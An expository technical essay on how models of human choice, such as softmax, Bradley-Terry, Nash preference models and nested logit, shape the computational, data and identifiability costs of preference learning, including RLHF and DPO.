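# Realistic models of human choice and the cost of learning from them

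## What a model of human choice does inside a learning algorithm

Preference learning means working out what people value from what they choose. Economists have done this for decades by studying purchases and journeys. In 2000, computer scientists took up a version called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward from a sequence of observed actions, such as a driver's route or the path along which someone guides a robot arm. A reward is a number that the learner assigns to an outcome to represent how much the person values it; economists call it utility. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both traditions and find that the two fields separately arrived at nearly the same mathematics.

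The learning algorithm relies on a choice model, which gives the probability of each choice a person could make, given their values and the available options. The algorithm observes the person's choices and uses the model in reverse to infer their values. Simple models are easy to use this way but are often wrong about how people choose. More accurate models may be slow to compute or need a lot of data, and some can't fully determine the person's values however much data the algorithm has.

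### Why choices alone settle nothing

Suppose someone in a café orders tea when coffee is also available. The most obvious explanation is that she prefers tea, but she could also prefer coffee and reliably pick the worse option. Or she might order tea out of habit whatever she values, in which case we can infer nothing about her tastes from the order. All three explanations predict her choice perfectly, so watching her order tea a thousand more times would not help us distinguish them.

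*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a reward and a planner, which is the procedure that turns the reward into behaviour. The learner sees only the policy that the two produce together, meaning what the person does in each situation. The paper's first theorem is that for any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The proof is that a planner can ignore the reward and output that policy.

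A learning algorithm needs a choice model because it infers the unknown reward from the likelihood, which is the probability the model gives to the observed choices as a function of that reward. Without an assumption about how preferences affect orders, the probability that someone who loves coffee orders tea is undefined, and so is the likelihood.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation of behaviour does not help identify a person's reward. Once the policy is known, a planner that ignores the reward has a very short description, while a sensible account of a human has to spell out all the biases. Any sensible pair of planner and reward also has a counterpart that is about equally simple, in which the planner minimises and the reward's sign is reversed. The argument is partly informal, since simplicity depends on the description language, and they grant that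 the result fails in some contrived languages. Still, it is hard to avoid the conclusion that someone has to put in an assumption about how people decide. People do this all the time when they judge each other irrational, and they often agree, which suggests that they share such assumptions without having derived them from behaviour.

### The softmax choice model

The assumption that most work puts in is the softmax choice model, also called the logit, Luce or Boltzmann-rational model. The probability of a choice is proportional to the exponential of its reward:

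$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}$$

Here $C$ is the set of options, $r(c)$ is the reward of option $c$, and $\beta$ is the rationality parameter, which sets how reliably the person picks the better option. The denominator, called the normaliser, is a sum over all the options, and dividing by it turns the scores into probabilities.

When the rewards of two options differ by 1, the person picks the better one 73% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 88% of the time at $\beta = 2$. At $\beta = 0$ the person picks each option half the time, and as $\beta$ grows the rate of mistakes approaches zero.

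The learner can run the model backwards to infer preferences from choices. Suppose it starts out undecided between "tea is better by 1" and "coffee is better by 1", with $\beta = 1$. One order of tea raises the probability of the first hypothesis to 73%, and three in a row raise it to 95%. With $\beta = 2$, a single order raises it to 88%. So the rationality parameter also controls how much the learner infers from each choice, and if a designer sets it too high, the learner becomes too confident too quickly. Choices alone cannot correct the setting in this example, because the formula depends only on the product of $\beta$ and the reward gap, so a careful person with mild preferences can make the same choices as a careless person with strong ones.

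One derivation of softmax, which Rawat and Rust trace through the economics literature, assumes that the person always takes the best option, but that each option's reward includes a shock that the person sees and the observer does not. If the shocks are independent draws from the type 1 extreme value distribution, softmax follows exactly. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) instead derives softmax as the distribution that assumes least about a person who settles for options that are, on average, within some distance of the best. Neither derivation is evidence that people choose this way. Rawat and Rust acknowledge that the extreme value assumption is restrictive and say its great merit is computational, because it gives an explicit formula, while normally distributed shocks would need heavy numerical work.

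### One formula, very different sums

Jeon and colleagues' main contribution was to show how widely the formula applies. They call human behaviour a reward-rational choice if it can be described as an approximately reward-maximising choice from a set of options. This description requires the set itself and a grounding function, which maps each option to something the robot might do, so that the option has a reward. When a person presses a robot's off switch, for instance, the options are "off" and "do nothing". "Off" maps to the robot stopping where it is and "do nothing" to the robot carrying on, so the learner concludes that stopping was probably better.

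Comparisons and demonstrations then differ only in the set of options. In a comparison, the person sees two behaviours and picks one. With two options, softmax reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, which is the standard choice for training language models on human preferences. In a demonstration, the person shows the robot what to do, and the options are everything the person could have shown. Nobody lists these options, which is convenient, but Jeon and colleagues point out that the learner may assume the wrong set and infer a worse reward as a result.

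The formula stays the same while the size of the normaliser changes enormously:

| What the person does | What the person could have done | Terms in the normaliser |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two behaviours | Picked either one | 2 |
| Switches a robot off | Switched it off or let it continue | 2 |
| Demonstrates a task with four actions over 20 steps | Shown any sequence of actions | about 10^12 |
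| Writes a reward function for a robot | Written any other candidate function | one per function, each with its own planning problem |

The third row is $4^{20}$, roughly 1.1 trillion sequences. A computer that scored a million of them a second would need nearly 13 days for each candidate reward. In continuous spaces the sum becomes an integral, which *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the main computational challenge in one leading family of IRL methods.

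To avoid adding up the trillion terms directly, learning algorithms usually treat the task as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice made of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving between states. The learner can then apply softmax at each step, over four actions instead of a trillion sequences. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), which works within Jeon and colleagues' framework, writes the likelihood of a demonstration this way. But the score of each action has to include everything that follows from it, and finding those scores means solving a planning problem (in the economists' version, a "soft" Bellman equation). The step-by-step model is also not quite equivalent to softmax over whole sequences, since it can favour paths with fewer branches even when total rewards are equal.

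Leaving out the normaliser can lead a robot to the wrong conclusion about what a person wants. *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions* (Hoegerman and Losey, 2023) gives an example in which a robot is learning whether a person wants a cup carried horizontally or vertically. If $s$ is the cup's angle, from 0 (horizontal) to $\pi/2$ (vertical), the reward is $-5(s+1)$ if the person wants it horizontal and $-(\pi/2 - s)$ if they want it vertical. The person holds the cup at exactly 0, which is the best possible demonstration under the first reward and the worst possible under the second. Yet the raw scores at $\beta = 1$ are $e^{-5} \approx 0.007$ for "horizontal" and $e^{-1.57} \approx 0.21$ for "vertical", because the first reward is low at every angle. The robot gives "horizontal" a 3% chance without the normaliser and a 95% chance with it.

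The normaliser sets the scale by comparing what the person did with what they could have done. Hoegerman and Losey prove that leaving it out is harmless when it has the same value for every candidate reward, but they show that this is a special case. When the reward is a weighted sum of features and the weight vector has a fixed length, the features of all possible behaviours would have to lie on a sphere around zero for the normaliser to be the same for every reward.

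### The second normaliser

So far the learner has compared only two candidate rewards. Computing a full Bayesian posterior, a probability for every reward the person might have, requires a second normaliser. Bayes' rule multiplies each reward's likelihood by its prior probability, then divides by the total over all rewards so that the results sum to one. If a reward consists of ten weights and each can take 100 values, that total covers $10^{20}$ rewards, each of which needs its own normaliser over behaviours. Hoegerman and Losey call this problem doubly intractable, as *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) did earlier for people who write reward functions.

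The sum over behaviours causes more trouble than the sum over rewards. Markov chain Monte Carlo, the standard sampling method, moves from one candidate reward to another by comparing their posterior probabilities. The sum over rewards is the same for both candidates and cancels, but the sum over behaviours differs between them and does not. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) also distinguishes the two sums by the computation they need, since the sum inside the likelihood requires a policy for every option, while the sum over rewards requires no additional planning.

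Many systems avoid the second normaliser by looking for the single reward with the highest likelihood. They lose the measure of uncertainty, which a cautious learner would use to decide when to ask a question or refrain from acting.

### Four costs

"Cost" covers several things here, and a change of choice model can raise one of them while leaving the others alone.

The computation needed to evaluate the likelihood once depends on the kind of data. A comparison takes two exponentials, while a demonstration requires solving a planning problem. Rawat and Rust explain that one sweep of the simplest planning method takes a number of operations proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. With four actions and 1,000 states, that is about 4 million operations. If the state consists of three quantities, each on a 100-point scale, there are a million states and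 a sweep takes about 4 trillion operations, unless the problem has some structure to exploit.

The algorithm then searches for the best parameters, repeating that computation for each candidate. In a plain softmax model with a reward that is a weighted sum of features, the search is routine because every local maximum of the log-likelihood is also a global one. With extra unknowns, such as how far ahead the person plans, this may no longer hold. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that the original Bayesian method solves the whole planning problem at every step, possibly thousands of times. They search over the long-run values of actions instead of over rewards, because computing those values from a reward requires planning, while recovering the reward from the values takes little more than a subtraction. *Q-based Variational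 Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same approach. The choice model is unchanged, so the heavy computation was partly due to the algorithm.

Learning also requires data, and the number of observations needed to reach a stated accuracy is called the sample complexity. Estimating a reward gap of 1 with a standard error of 0.1, at $\beta = 1$, takes about 500 choices, and halving the error takes four times as many. If the gap is 5, the same precision takes about 15,000 choices, because the person almost never errs and the frequency of mistakes is what shows how much better the better option is. With the same number of choices, a model with more unknowns generally estimates each one less precisely.

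The last problem is lack of identifiability. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would single out one answer. If it is not identifiable, neither a faster computer nor more data of that kind will help. Rawat and Rust give an example in which the reward of each action is set equal to the logarithm of how often people take it. This reward fits the behaviour perfectly but is generally wrong. If a driver takes a dull road because it leads to the beach, for instance, this reward assigns the value to the road itself. It predicts her behaviour well until someone closes the way from the road to the beach, after which it wrongly predicts that she will still take the road.

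Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing the same person in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics determines their reward up to a constant. The proof assumes the planner is known. If it isn't, the ambiguity between planner and reward that Armstrong and Mindermann found can remain no matter how many environments the person is observed in.

### More flexible or more realistic?

When people call a choice model "richer", they may mean that it is more flexible, and so fits more patterns of behaviour, or that it is more realistic, and so closer to how people decide. A model can be flexible without being realistic. For example, a model that allows Armstrong and Mindermann's planner that ignores the reward can fit any behaviour, but nobody thinks people work this way, and the reward then plays no part in explaining what they do.

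A more realistic model can even be less flexible and need less computation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) cites a 2012 experiment in which models that look only a few steps ahead explained people's choices better than a model that plans to the end. *Beyond the Post Hoc User Study* (2026), on how people read charts, limits its simulated readers to a few short routines and defends this limit both as a psychological assumption and as a way to keep the computation manageable.

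The case for realism is that misspecification, a mismatch between the assumed choice model and the way people really choose, causes errors in the inferred reward. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) argues that if softmax cannot explain what people do when the reward is known, it cannot recover the right reward from what they do. The paper's alternative model predicted human behaviour better in experiments. The paper leaves to later work whether the model also infers rewards better, which better prediction does not guarantee, as the driver and the beach show.

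Many researchers, however, expect more realistic models to make learning harder. In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, Lindner and El-Assady (2022) argue for such models but concede that researchers use simple ones mainly because they keep learning tractable. They write, "Developing more realistic human models will likely make RL [reinforcement learning] more difficult." Lindner (2023) repeated the prediction in a summary of the same title and added that the resulting algorithms would be more robust.

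This is a reasonable guess, but it comes from a position paper that reports no experiment on the point. The guess also does not specify which of the four costs should rise, and the short-sighted planners above already look like an exception for the first. One can still test it because, as Bajgar and colleagues observe, a different model of the person in the Bayesian framework just means a different likelihood function. One can therefore swap the choice model, keep the rest of the learner as it is, and see which costs change.

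## Pairwise comparisons: the Bradley–Terry model in language-model training

Language-model developers commonly collect comparisons, in which a model writes two responses to a prompt and an annotator picks the better one. Comparisons are the easiest data for a preference learner to interpret. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward to these picks and then train the language model to write responses with a high reward. The Bradley–Terry model makes both stages easier, but it gives each response a single number, which cannot represent some patterns of preference.

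### Fitting the reward

Choices cannot separate the rationality parameter from the scale of the reward, so developers fix it at 1. The probability that the annotator prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ for prompt $x$ is then

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities over all the picks. If $\theta$ stands for the reward's parameters and $\Delta$ for the difference in reward, one pick contributes this much to the gradient:

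$$\big(1 - \sigma(\Delta)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta r(x,y_w) - \nabla_\theta r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The factor in front is the model's predicted probability of the opposite choice to the one the annotator made. Other things equal, a choice the model predicted with 95% probability moves the parameters a tenth as far as one it predicted with 50% probability.

Suppose the reward is linear in its parameters, $r = \theta \cdot \phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ is a list of features such as length or politeness. Let $d$ be the chosen response's features minus the rejected one's. Each pick then adds $\log \sigma(\theta \cdot d)$ to the log-likelihood. The matrix of second derivatives of this term is $-\sigma(1-\sigma)\,dd^\top$, which is never positive in any direction, so the log-likelihood is concave and every local maximum is a global one. But if some $\theta$ ranks every pair in the data correctly, scaling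 it up always raises the likelihood, and the designer has to add a penalty on large weights or stop the search early.

Reward models for language are neural networks. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization*, developers often start from the language model and add a final layer that outputs one number. The log-likelihood is still concave in the rewards, but the rewards are no longer linear in the network's weights, so the log-likelihood may have more than one peak as a function of the weights. Each comparison still takes only two evaluations of the network, however many other responses the model could have written.

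One ambiguity also remains in the reward. Adding any amount that depends only on the prompt doesn't change the difference in reward between any two responses to that prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that it doesn't change the best policy either, so nobody needs to resolve the ambiguity.

### Direct preference optimisation

The second stage of RLHF is the expensive one. It looks for a policy $\pi$, here the probabilities that the language model gives to possible responses, that maximises

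$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses from $\pi$. The second term therefore penalises moving away from the reference, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The usual method generates responses from the model throughout training and scores each one with the reward.

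Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, avoids this in four steps. It begins with the exact solution of the problem above. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one response to another cannot help, so $r - \lambda \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ must have the same value for every response. This gives

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}}{Z(x)}$$

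The normaliser $Z(x)$ is a sum over every response the model could generate. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces and responses of 100 pieces, the sum has about $10^{470}$ terms.

The second step takes logarithms and solves for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \lambda \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \lambda \log Z(x)$$

The third step puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\lambda \log Z(x)$, and it cancels in the subtraction. The last step replaces $\pi_r$ with the language model in training, $\pi_\theta$, and minimises the negative log-likelihood of the picks. If $\rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the factor by which training has multiplied a response's probability, each pick contributes

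$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\lambda \log \frac{\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_l)}\right)$$

Each pick now requires four probabilities and no sum over responses. Suppose the reference gives the preferred response a probability of 2% and the other 4%, and the trained model gives each 3%. Training has doubled the odds of the preferred response relative to the other. At $\lambda = 1$, the model therefore predicts that annotators prefer it two times in three. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the same shift predicts only 52%, and the model would have to multiply the odds by $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ to predict two in three. A mild preference can therefore move the model far from the reference when the penalty is light. If annotators always pick the same response, no finite shift can fit their choices exactly, which is one reason *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes DPO as prone to overfitting.

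DPO requires less computation than reinforcement learning, but its data must cover more responses. According to a theorem by Song and colleagues, reported in Raheja and Pochhi's survey, methods such as DPO that learn from a fixed dataset need it to cover the responses that any candidate policy might generate. Reinforcement learning that generates new responses during training only needs coverage of the best policy's responses.

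The cancellation works because the choice probability depends on the two rewards only through their difference, so the logistic shape of $\sigma$ is not needed. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *DPO Unchained* that the shortcut works for any choice model of the form $F(u(x,y) - u(x,y'))$, where $u$ scores each response and $F$ is strictly increasing. One example is the Thurstone model, which uses the normal distribution instead of the logistic. The two choice probabilities can also sum to less than one, so the model can describe an annotator who declines to choose because the responses are hard to compare. The shortcut fails if the annotator rejects both responses because neither is good enough, since that decision depends on the level of the rewards and $Z(x)$ no longer cancels.

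Their main theorem pairs any strictly increasing training loss with any of these choice models, so a developer who uses a DPO-style loss does not have to assume Bradley–Terry. Still, every model in the family gives each response one score. If A scores higher than B, and B higher than C, then A scores higher than C, so C cannot beat A more than half the time under any choice of $F$.

### A cycle of preferences

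Suppose annotators compare responses A, B and C, with each pair compared equally often. They prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two times in three, so each response wins half of its comparisons. The gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to a response's reward is its number of wins minus the number the model predicts, so the gradient is zero when all three rewards are equal. Since the log-likelihood is concave, no other rewards fit better.

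The best Bradley–Terry model therefore predicts 50% for every pair. Its log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to each pick, is $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. A model with the right probabilities would reach

$$-\tfrac{2}{3}\ln\tfrac{2}{3} - \tfrac{1}{3}\ln\tfrac{1}{3} \approx 0.637$$

More data cannot close this gap, but it makes the gap easy to detect. After 100 comparisons, the evidence would typically favour the cyclic probabilities by nearly 300 to one.

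The fitted reward also depends on which pairs the annotators see. If they compare A with B and B with C but never A with C, Bradley–Terry fits the data perfectly, with a reward gap of 0.693 in each pair. It then predicts that A beats C 80% of the time, when the true figure is 33%. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives this dependence on the training distribution as one reason to abandon rewards.

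Psychologists have long asked whether individual people have cyclic preferences, but a group can have them even if each member is consistent. If a third of the annotators rank the responses ABC, a third BCA and a third CAB, their pooled picks produce the cycle above. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that most theoretical work nevertheless assumes the probability of preferring one response to another is a function of the difference in their rewards, and so rules out cycles.

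### Requiring only a consistent order

Bradley–Terry can also fail when preferences contain no cycle. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time. Each reward gap is then about 2.2, and because gaps add up, the model predicts that A beats C 98.8% of the time. But an annotator who knows the right order and makes a mistake on one comparison in ten, whatever the pair, would pick A over C only 90% of the time.

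Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, study a model that assumes an order among the items without specifying a formula for the choice probabilities. The items have a true ranking, and if $i$ ranks above $j$, then $i$ beats any third item at least as often as $j$ does. This condition, called strong stochastic transitivity, holds for every model that applies an increasing function to score differences, and for the annotator who errs one time in ten.

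Shah and colleagues give an example with four cars that travel 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres per litre and rank in the same order for comfort. A buyer always takes the more economical car if the difference is at least 10 kilometres per litre, and otherwise judges mostly by comfort. The buyer picks car 1 over car 2 six times in eight and car 3 over car 4 five times in eight, so if each car had a single score, the gap between 1 and 2 would have to be larger than the gap between 3 and 4. The gap between 1 and 3 would then be larger than the gap between 2 and 4, since both include the gap between 2 and 3, and the buyer would pick car 1 over car 3 more often than car 2 over car 4. But the buyer picks car 1 over car 3 seven times in eight, and always picks car 2 over car 4 because they differ by 12 kilometres per litre. No set of scores can therefore reproduce these probabilities, even though the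 buyer ranks the cars consistently.

Shah and colleagues consider $n$ items with one comparison for each pair, and measure the mean squared error of the estimated probabilities. When a model like Bradley–Terry is correct, fitting it gives an error proportional to $1/n$. Under strong stochastic transitivity alone, the best possible error lies between constant multiples of $1/n$ and $(\log n)^2/n$. This much larger family of models therefore needs at most a logarithmic factor more data.

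The estimator that achieves this error is hard to compute. It searches every possible ranking for the best-fitting table of probabilities, and 20 items already have $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ rankings. Shah and colleagues suspected that no algorithm could compute the estimate in time polynomial in $n$, but did not prove it. The efficient method they analysed treats the table of outcomes as a matrix and removes its weaker components as noise. Its error falls only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, and they proved that their analysis could not be improved.

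Avoiding a slow algorithm can therefore require more data. When annotators see only some of the pairs, the squared error falls as $1/m$ for Bradley–Terry and as $1/\sqrt{m}$ for the filtering method, where $m$ is the number of comparisons per item. Leaving constants aside, reaching a typical error of 10 percentage points takes about 100 comparisons per item with Bradley–Terry and 10,000 with filtering. But Bradley–Terry has this advantage only when the model is roughly right. For some tables with a consistent order, its error stays above a fixed level no matter how many items there are.

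In the special case where no pair is close to evenly matched, Shah and colleagues found a polynomial-time algorithm with nearly the best possible error, but its running time still grew too fast for them to include it in their simulations. These results date from 2015, and later algorithms may have narrowed the gap.

A weaker assumption than strong stochastic transitivity requires only that the higher-ranked item win at least half of its comparisons with a lower-ranked one. Shah and colleagues prove that the worst-case error under this assumption is nearly as large as with no assumption at all. Strong stochastic transitivity reduces the error because it allows comparisons with other items to inform the estimate for each pair.

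### Allowing any pairwise probabilities

Cycles violate even the weaker condition, so a learner that has to represent them needs a model that doesn't rank the items. The most general such model has a separate probability for each pair. For 1,000 items, that is 499,500 parameters, whereas Bradley–Terry has 999 (one reward per item, minus one because only differences between rewards matter). When the pairs are close to even, estimating each probability to within about five percentage points takes 100 comparisons per pair, or about 50 million in total. Bradley–Terry reaches the same average precision with about 100,000 comparisons if its assumptions hold.

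Some assumptions reduce the number of comparisons needed. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) assumes that the table of probabilities is approximately low-rank, so a few numbers per item nearly reproduce it. For the cycle of A, B and C, two coordinates per response are enough. If the three responses are equally spaced around a circle, and the margin between two of them depends on the sine of the angle from one to the other, each response beats the next one around the circle by the same margin.

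A table won't work for language models because almost every response is new. Munos and colleagues instead train a neural network that reads the prompt and both responses and outputs the probability that a person would prefer the first. This network can represent cycles and generalises to pairs that no annotator has seen. Computing the likelihood for a single pair takes as little computation as it does with Bradley–Terry, but using the network takes more. Comparing every pair among 100 candidate responses takes 4,950 evaluations, while a reward model needs 100.

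### What "best" means without a reward

In the cycle, every response loses to another one two times in three, so there is no best response to find. Munos and colleagues look for the best policy instead. They define it by a game in which two players each choose a policy, both policies write a response to the same prompt, and each player's payoff is the probability that a person prefers that player's response. The solution is

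$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} \; P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

This is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player gains by switching alone. The two payoffs always sum to one, so von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that a solution exists and wins at least half the time against any opponent. In the cycle, the solution is to give each of A, B and C a third of the time. Against an opponent who always gives A, this policy wins half the time when it gives A, a third of the time when it gives B and two-thirds of the time when it gives C, which averages to one half.

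Munos and colleagues point out that even when Bradley–Terry holds exactly, aiming for a high win rate is different from aiming for a high average reward. Suppose one policy always writes a response with reward 1, while another writes a response with reward 20 a tenth of the time and a response with reward 0 otherwise. The second policy has twice the average reward, but people prefer the first policy's response in about 66% of comparisons, so someone has to decide which measure to use when judging which policy is better.

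Munos and colleagues also argue that the equilibrium is more stable. Suppose the cycle becomes slightly uneven, so that C beats A 66.2% of the time, while A beats B and B beats C 66.9% of the time. The fitted rewards are then about 0.01 for A, 0 for B and −0.01 for C, and a policy that maximises only reward always gives A. A small change in the opposite direction makes it always give C. The equilibrium barely moves, with 33.8% each for A and C and 32.3% for B. The contrast is weaker in practice because RLHF includes the KL penalty. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and a reference that gives each response a third of the time, the reward-based policy gives A 36.7%, B 33.2% and C 30.1%.

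### Computing the equilibrium

Repeatedly training the policy to beat its current version can cycle instead of converging. For example, if the best reply to A is C, the best reply to C is B, and the best reply to B is A, training returns to A. With classical methods, only the average over all past policies converges, and using that average would require storing many copies of a large language model.

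Munos and colleagues avoid the storage with an algorithm called Nash-MD. At each step, the current policy generates one response, and a blend of the current policy and the initial one generates the other. The reward for an ordinary reinforcement-learning update is the preference network's probability that the first response wins. They prove that, for policies stored as tables, the latest policy itself converges to the equilibrium of a version of the game with a KL penalty. They also apply neural-network versions of the method to text summarisation, with another language model as the judge.

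The equilibrium has a form that makes the extra cost easy to see. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, write it as an equation that the policy must satisfy, which in the notation used here is

$$\log \pi^*(y) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\,P(y \succ \pi^*) + \text{constant}$$

DPO starts from the same solution, but with a reward $r(x,y)$ in place of $P(y \succ \pi^*)$, the response's win rate against the policy itself. A reward stays fixed during training, whereas this win rate changes whenever the policy does. Horwitz and colleagues also explain why a developer needs to keep only one model in memory. The payoffs sum to one, so both players have the same equilibrium policy and one model can play both sides.

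Work since 2025 has further reduced the resources needed for learning. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) analyses a simple form of self-play and proves that its latest policy converges with high probability, but finds that the method may be unstable. To address this, the paper proposes Nash Prox, which embeds the self-play updates in a proximal point method that keeps each new solution close to the previous one. The paper also tests Nash Prox on large language models.

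Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that, for general preferences, the number of comparisons needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the equilibrium grows as $1/\varepsilon$, where earlier work had $1/\varepsilon^2$. Halving the error therefore takes twice the data instead of four times. The rate for Bradley–Terry is also $1/\varepsilon$, so at first sight the richer model needs no more data.

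Matching rates do not make arbitrary pairwise probabilities quite as easy to learn as Bradley–Terry rewards, because the rates leave out the multipliers. In the version of Wu and colleagues' result for learning over repeated rounds, the bound also grows with the size and complexity of the set of candidate models, and a set that allows arbitrary pairwise probabilities is normally much larger than a set of rewards. Each round also requires computing an equilibrium for the current estimate, whereas Bradley–Terry requires only the best policy for a fixed reward.

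The equilibrium may not be the right target either. Horwitz and colleagues object that it still optimises an average win rate, which can hide a policy's worst failures and, where annotators disagree, treats a divisive response like a broadly acceptable one. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, call it pessimistic because it optimises against the worst possible opponent, which may not exist.

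### The case for keeping Bradley–Terry

Many uses of a reward depend only on how it orders responses, and Bradley–Terry can get the order right even when its probabilities are wrong. If annotators compare every pair equally often, the fitted rewards rank the responses by their total number of wins. This is because the gradient is zero only when each response's predicted wins equal its actual wins, and a higher reward always means more predicted wins. Under strong stochastic transitivity, a higher-ranked response has at least as high a win rate against every third response. So with enough balanced data, Bradley–Terry recovers the true ranking of any two responses whose overall win rates differ, including in the example of the four cars.

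Mild cycles need not do much damage either. Koriyama and Liang split preferences into a part that reward differences can explain and a cyclic remainder. They prove that when the remainder is small, the distance between the equilibrium and an RLHF solution is roughly proportional to it. The reward in that solution is a response's average advantage over the reference model's responses. In their procedure for computing the equilibrium, the first step gives approximately this RLHF policy, and the second includes the main correction for cycles. A developer who suspects mild cycles could therefore start from a reward and make one correction. The theorem doesn't establish whether the cycles in a particular dataset are mild, but comparing the log loss of a reward model and a pairwise model on held-out picks would give some indication.

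The argument from ranking is weaker when the reward is used for training, because RLHF and DPO also use the sizes of the reward differences. In the earlier example, the annotator makes an error one time in ten on every pair. With balanced data, the fitted rewards for A, B and C are about 1.6, 0 and −1.6. The order is correct, but the model predicts that A beats B 84% of the time and C 96% of the time, when both figures should be 90%. At $\lambda = 1$, the trained policy multiplies the odds of A over B by 5 and the odds of A over C by 26, although the annotator is equally reliable on both pairs.

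## Similar options: the red-bus problem and correlated noise

Bradley–Terry describes only choices between two options. When people choose from three or more, the softmax choice model also predicts how adding an option changes the probabilities of choosing the others, and these predictions are wrong when the new option resembles an existing one. Economists who forecast travel ran into this problem decades ago, and some of their solutions are much more demanding than others.

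### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

If we divide the softmax probability of one option by that of another, the normaliser cancels:

$$\frac{P(i)}{P(j)} = \exp\big(\beta\,(r(i) - r(j))\big)$$

No other option appears on the right-hand side, so the relative odds of two options don't depend on what any other option is like, or even on whether it is available. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), a name McFadden traces to Luce in *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location*.

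In the standard counterexample, which Bierlaire also uses in *Nested logit*, travellers who care only about time choose between a car and a red bus that take equally long. The rewards are equal, so half drive and half take the bus. Then the bus company adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. IIA keeps the odds of car against red bus at one to one, and the blue bus is as good as the red one, so softmax predicts that a third of travellers will choose each option. More plausibly, half would still drive and a quarter would take each bus.

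If half of travellers take the car and a quarter take each bus, a learner that assumes softmax will wrongly infer that the car's reward is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ higher than a bus's. It will then predict that 67% of travellers will drive if the blue bus stops running, when the true figure is 50%.

The mistake comes from the independent extreme value shocks behind softmax, which economists also assume in models of sequential choice. If the shocks are independent, adding a second bus gives the traveller another chance at an unusually attractive bus trip. But much of what the observer can't see, such as a dislike of crowds or a bus stop outside the door, affects both buses alike.

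Giving up IIA has a drawback, because the property lets a learner ignore most of the options. McFadden shows that if softmax holds, the learner can keep the chosen option, add a few others at random and compute the likelihood as if these were the only ones available. The estimates still approach the right values as data accumulate. For someone choosing among 10,000 homes, this could reduce the normaliser from 10,000 terms to ten, although each choice would then provide less information.

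Softmax can also forecast well despite this problem. In ACCESS Magazine, McFadden recalls that his team used it to predict ridership on BART, a rail system then under construction around San Francisco. They forecast that BART would carry 6.3% of work trips, while the official forecast was about 15%. In 1975 it carried 6.2%. McFadden admits that they were partly right for the wrong reasons, since they overestimated bus use once BART was running. IIA would cause an error in that direction if trains compete more with buses than with cars, though he doesn't name it as the cause.

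### Nested logit

Nested logit puts similar options in a group, or nest, whose members have correlated shocks. With the rationality parameter fixed at 1 and the two buses in a nest, the probability of driving is

$$P(\text{car}) = \frac{e^{r_{\text{car}}}}{e^{r_{\text{car}}} + \left(e^{r_{\text{red}}/(1-\tau)} + e^{r_{\text{blue}}/(1-\tau)}\right)^{1-\tau}}$$

The nesting parameter $\tau$ measures how similar the buses are, from 0 for independent shocks up to a limit of 1 for identical ones. The buses share the remaining probability according to a softmax of their rewards divided by $1-\tau$.

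If all three rewards are zero, every exponential equals 1 and the bracket becomes $2^{1-\tau}$. At $\tau = 0.5$ this is about 1.41, so the car gets $1/2.41$, or 41%, and each bus gets 29%. At $\tau = 0$ the model reduces to softmax, and each option gets one third. As $\tau$ approaches 1, the car's share approaches one half and each bus's share approaches one quarter.

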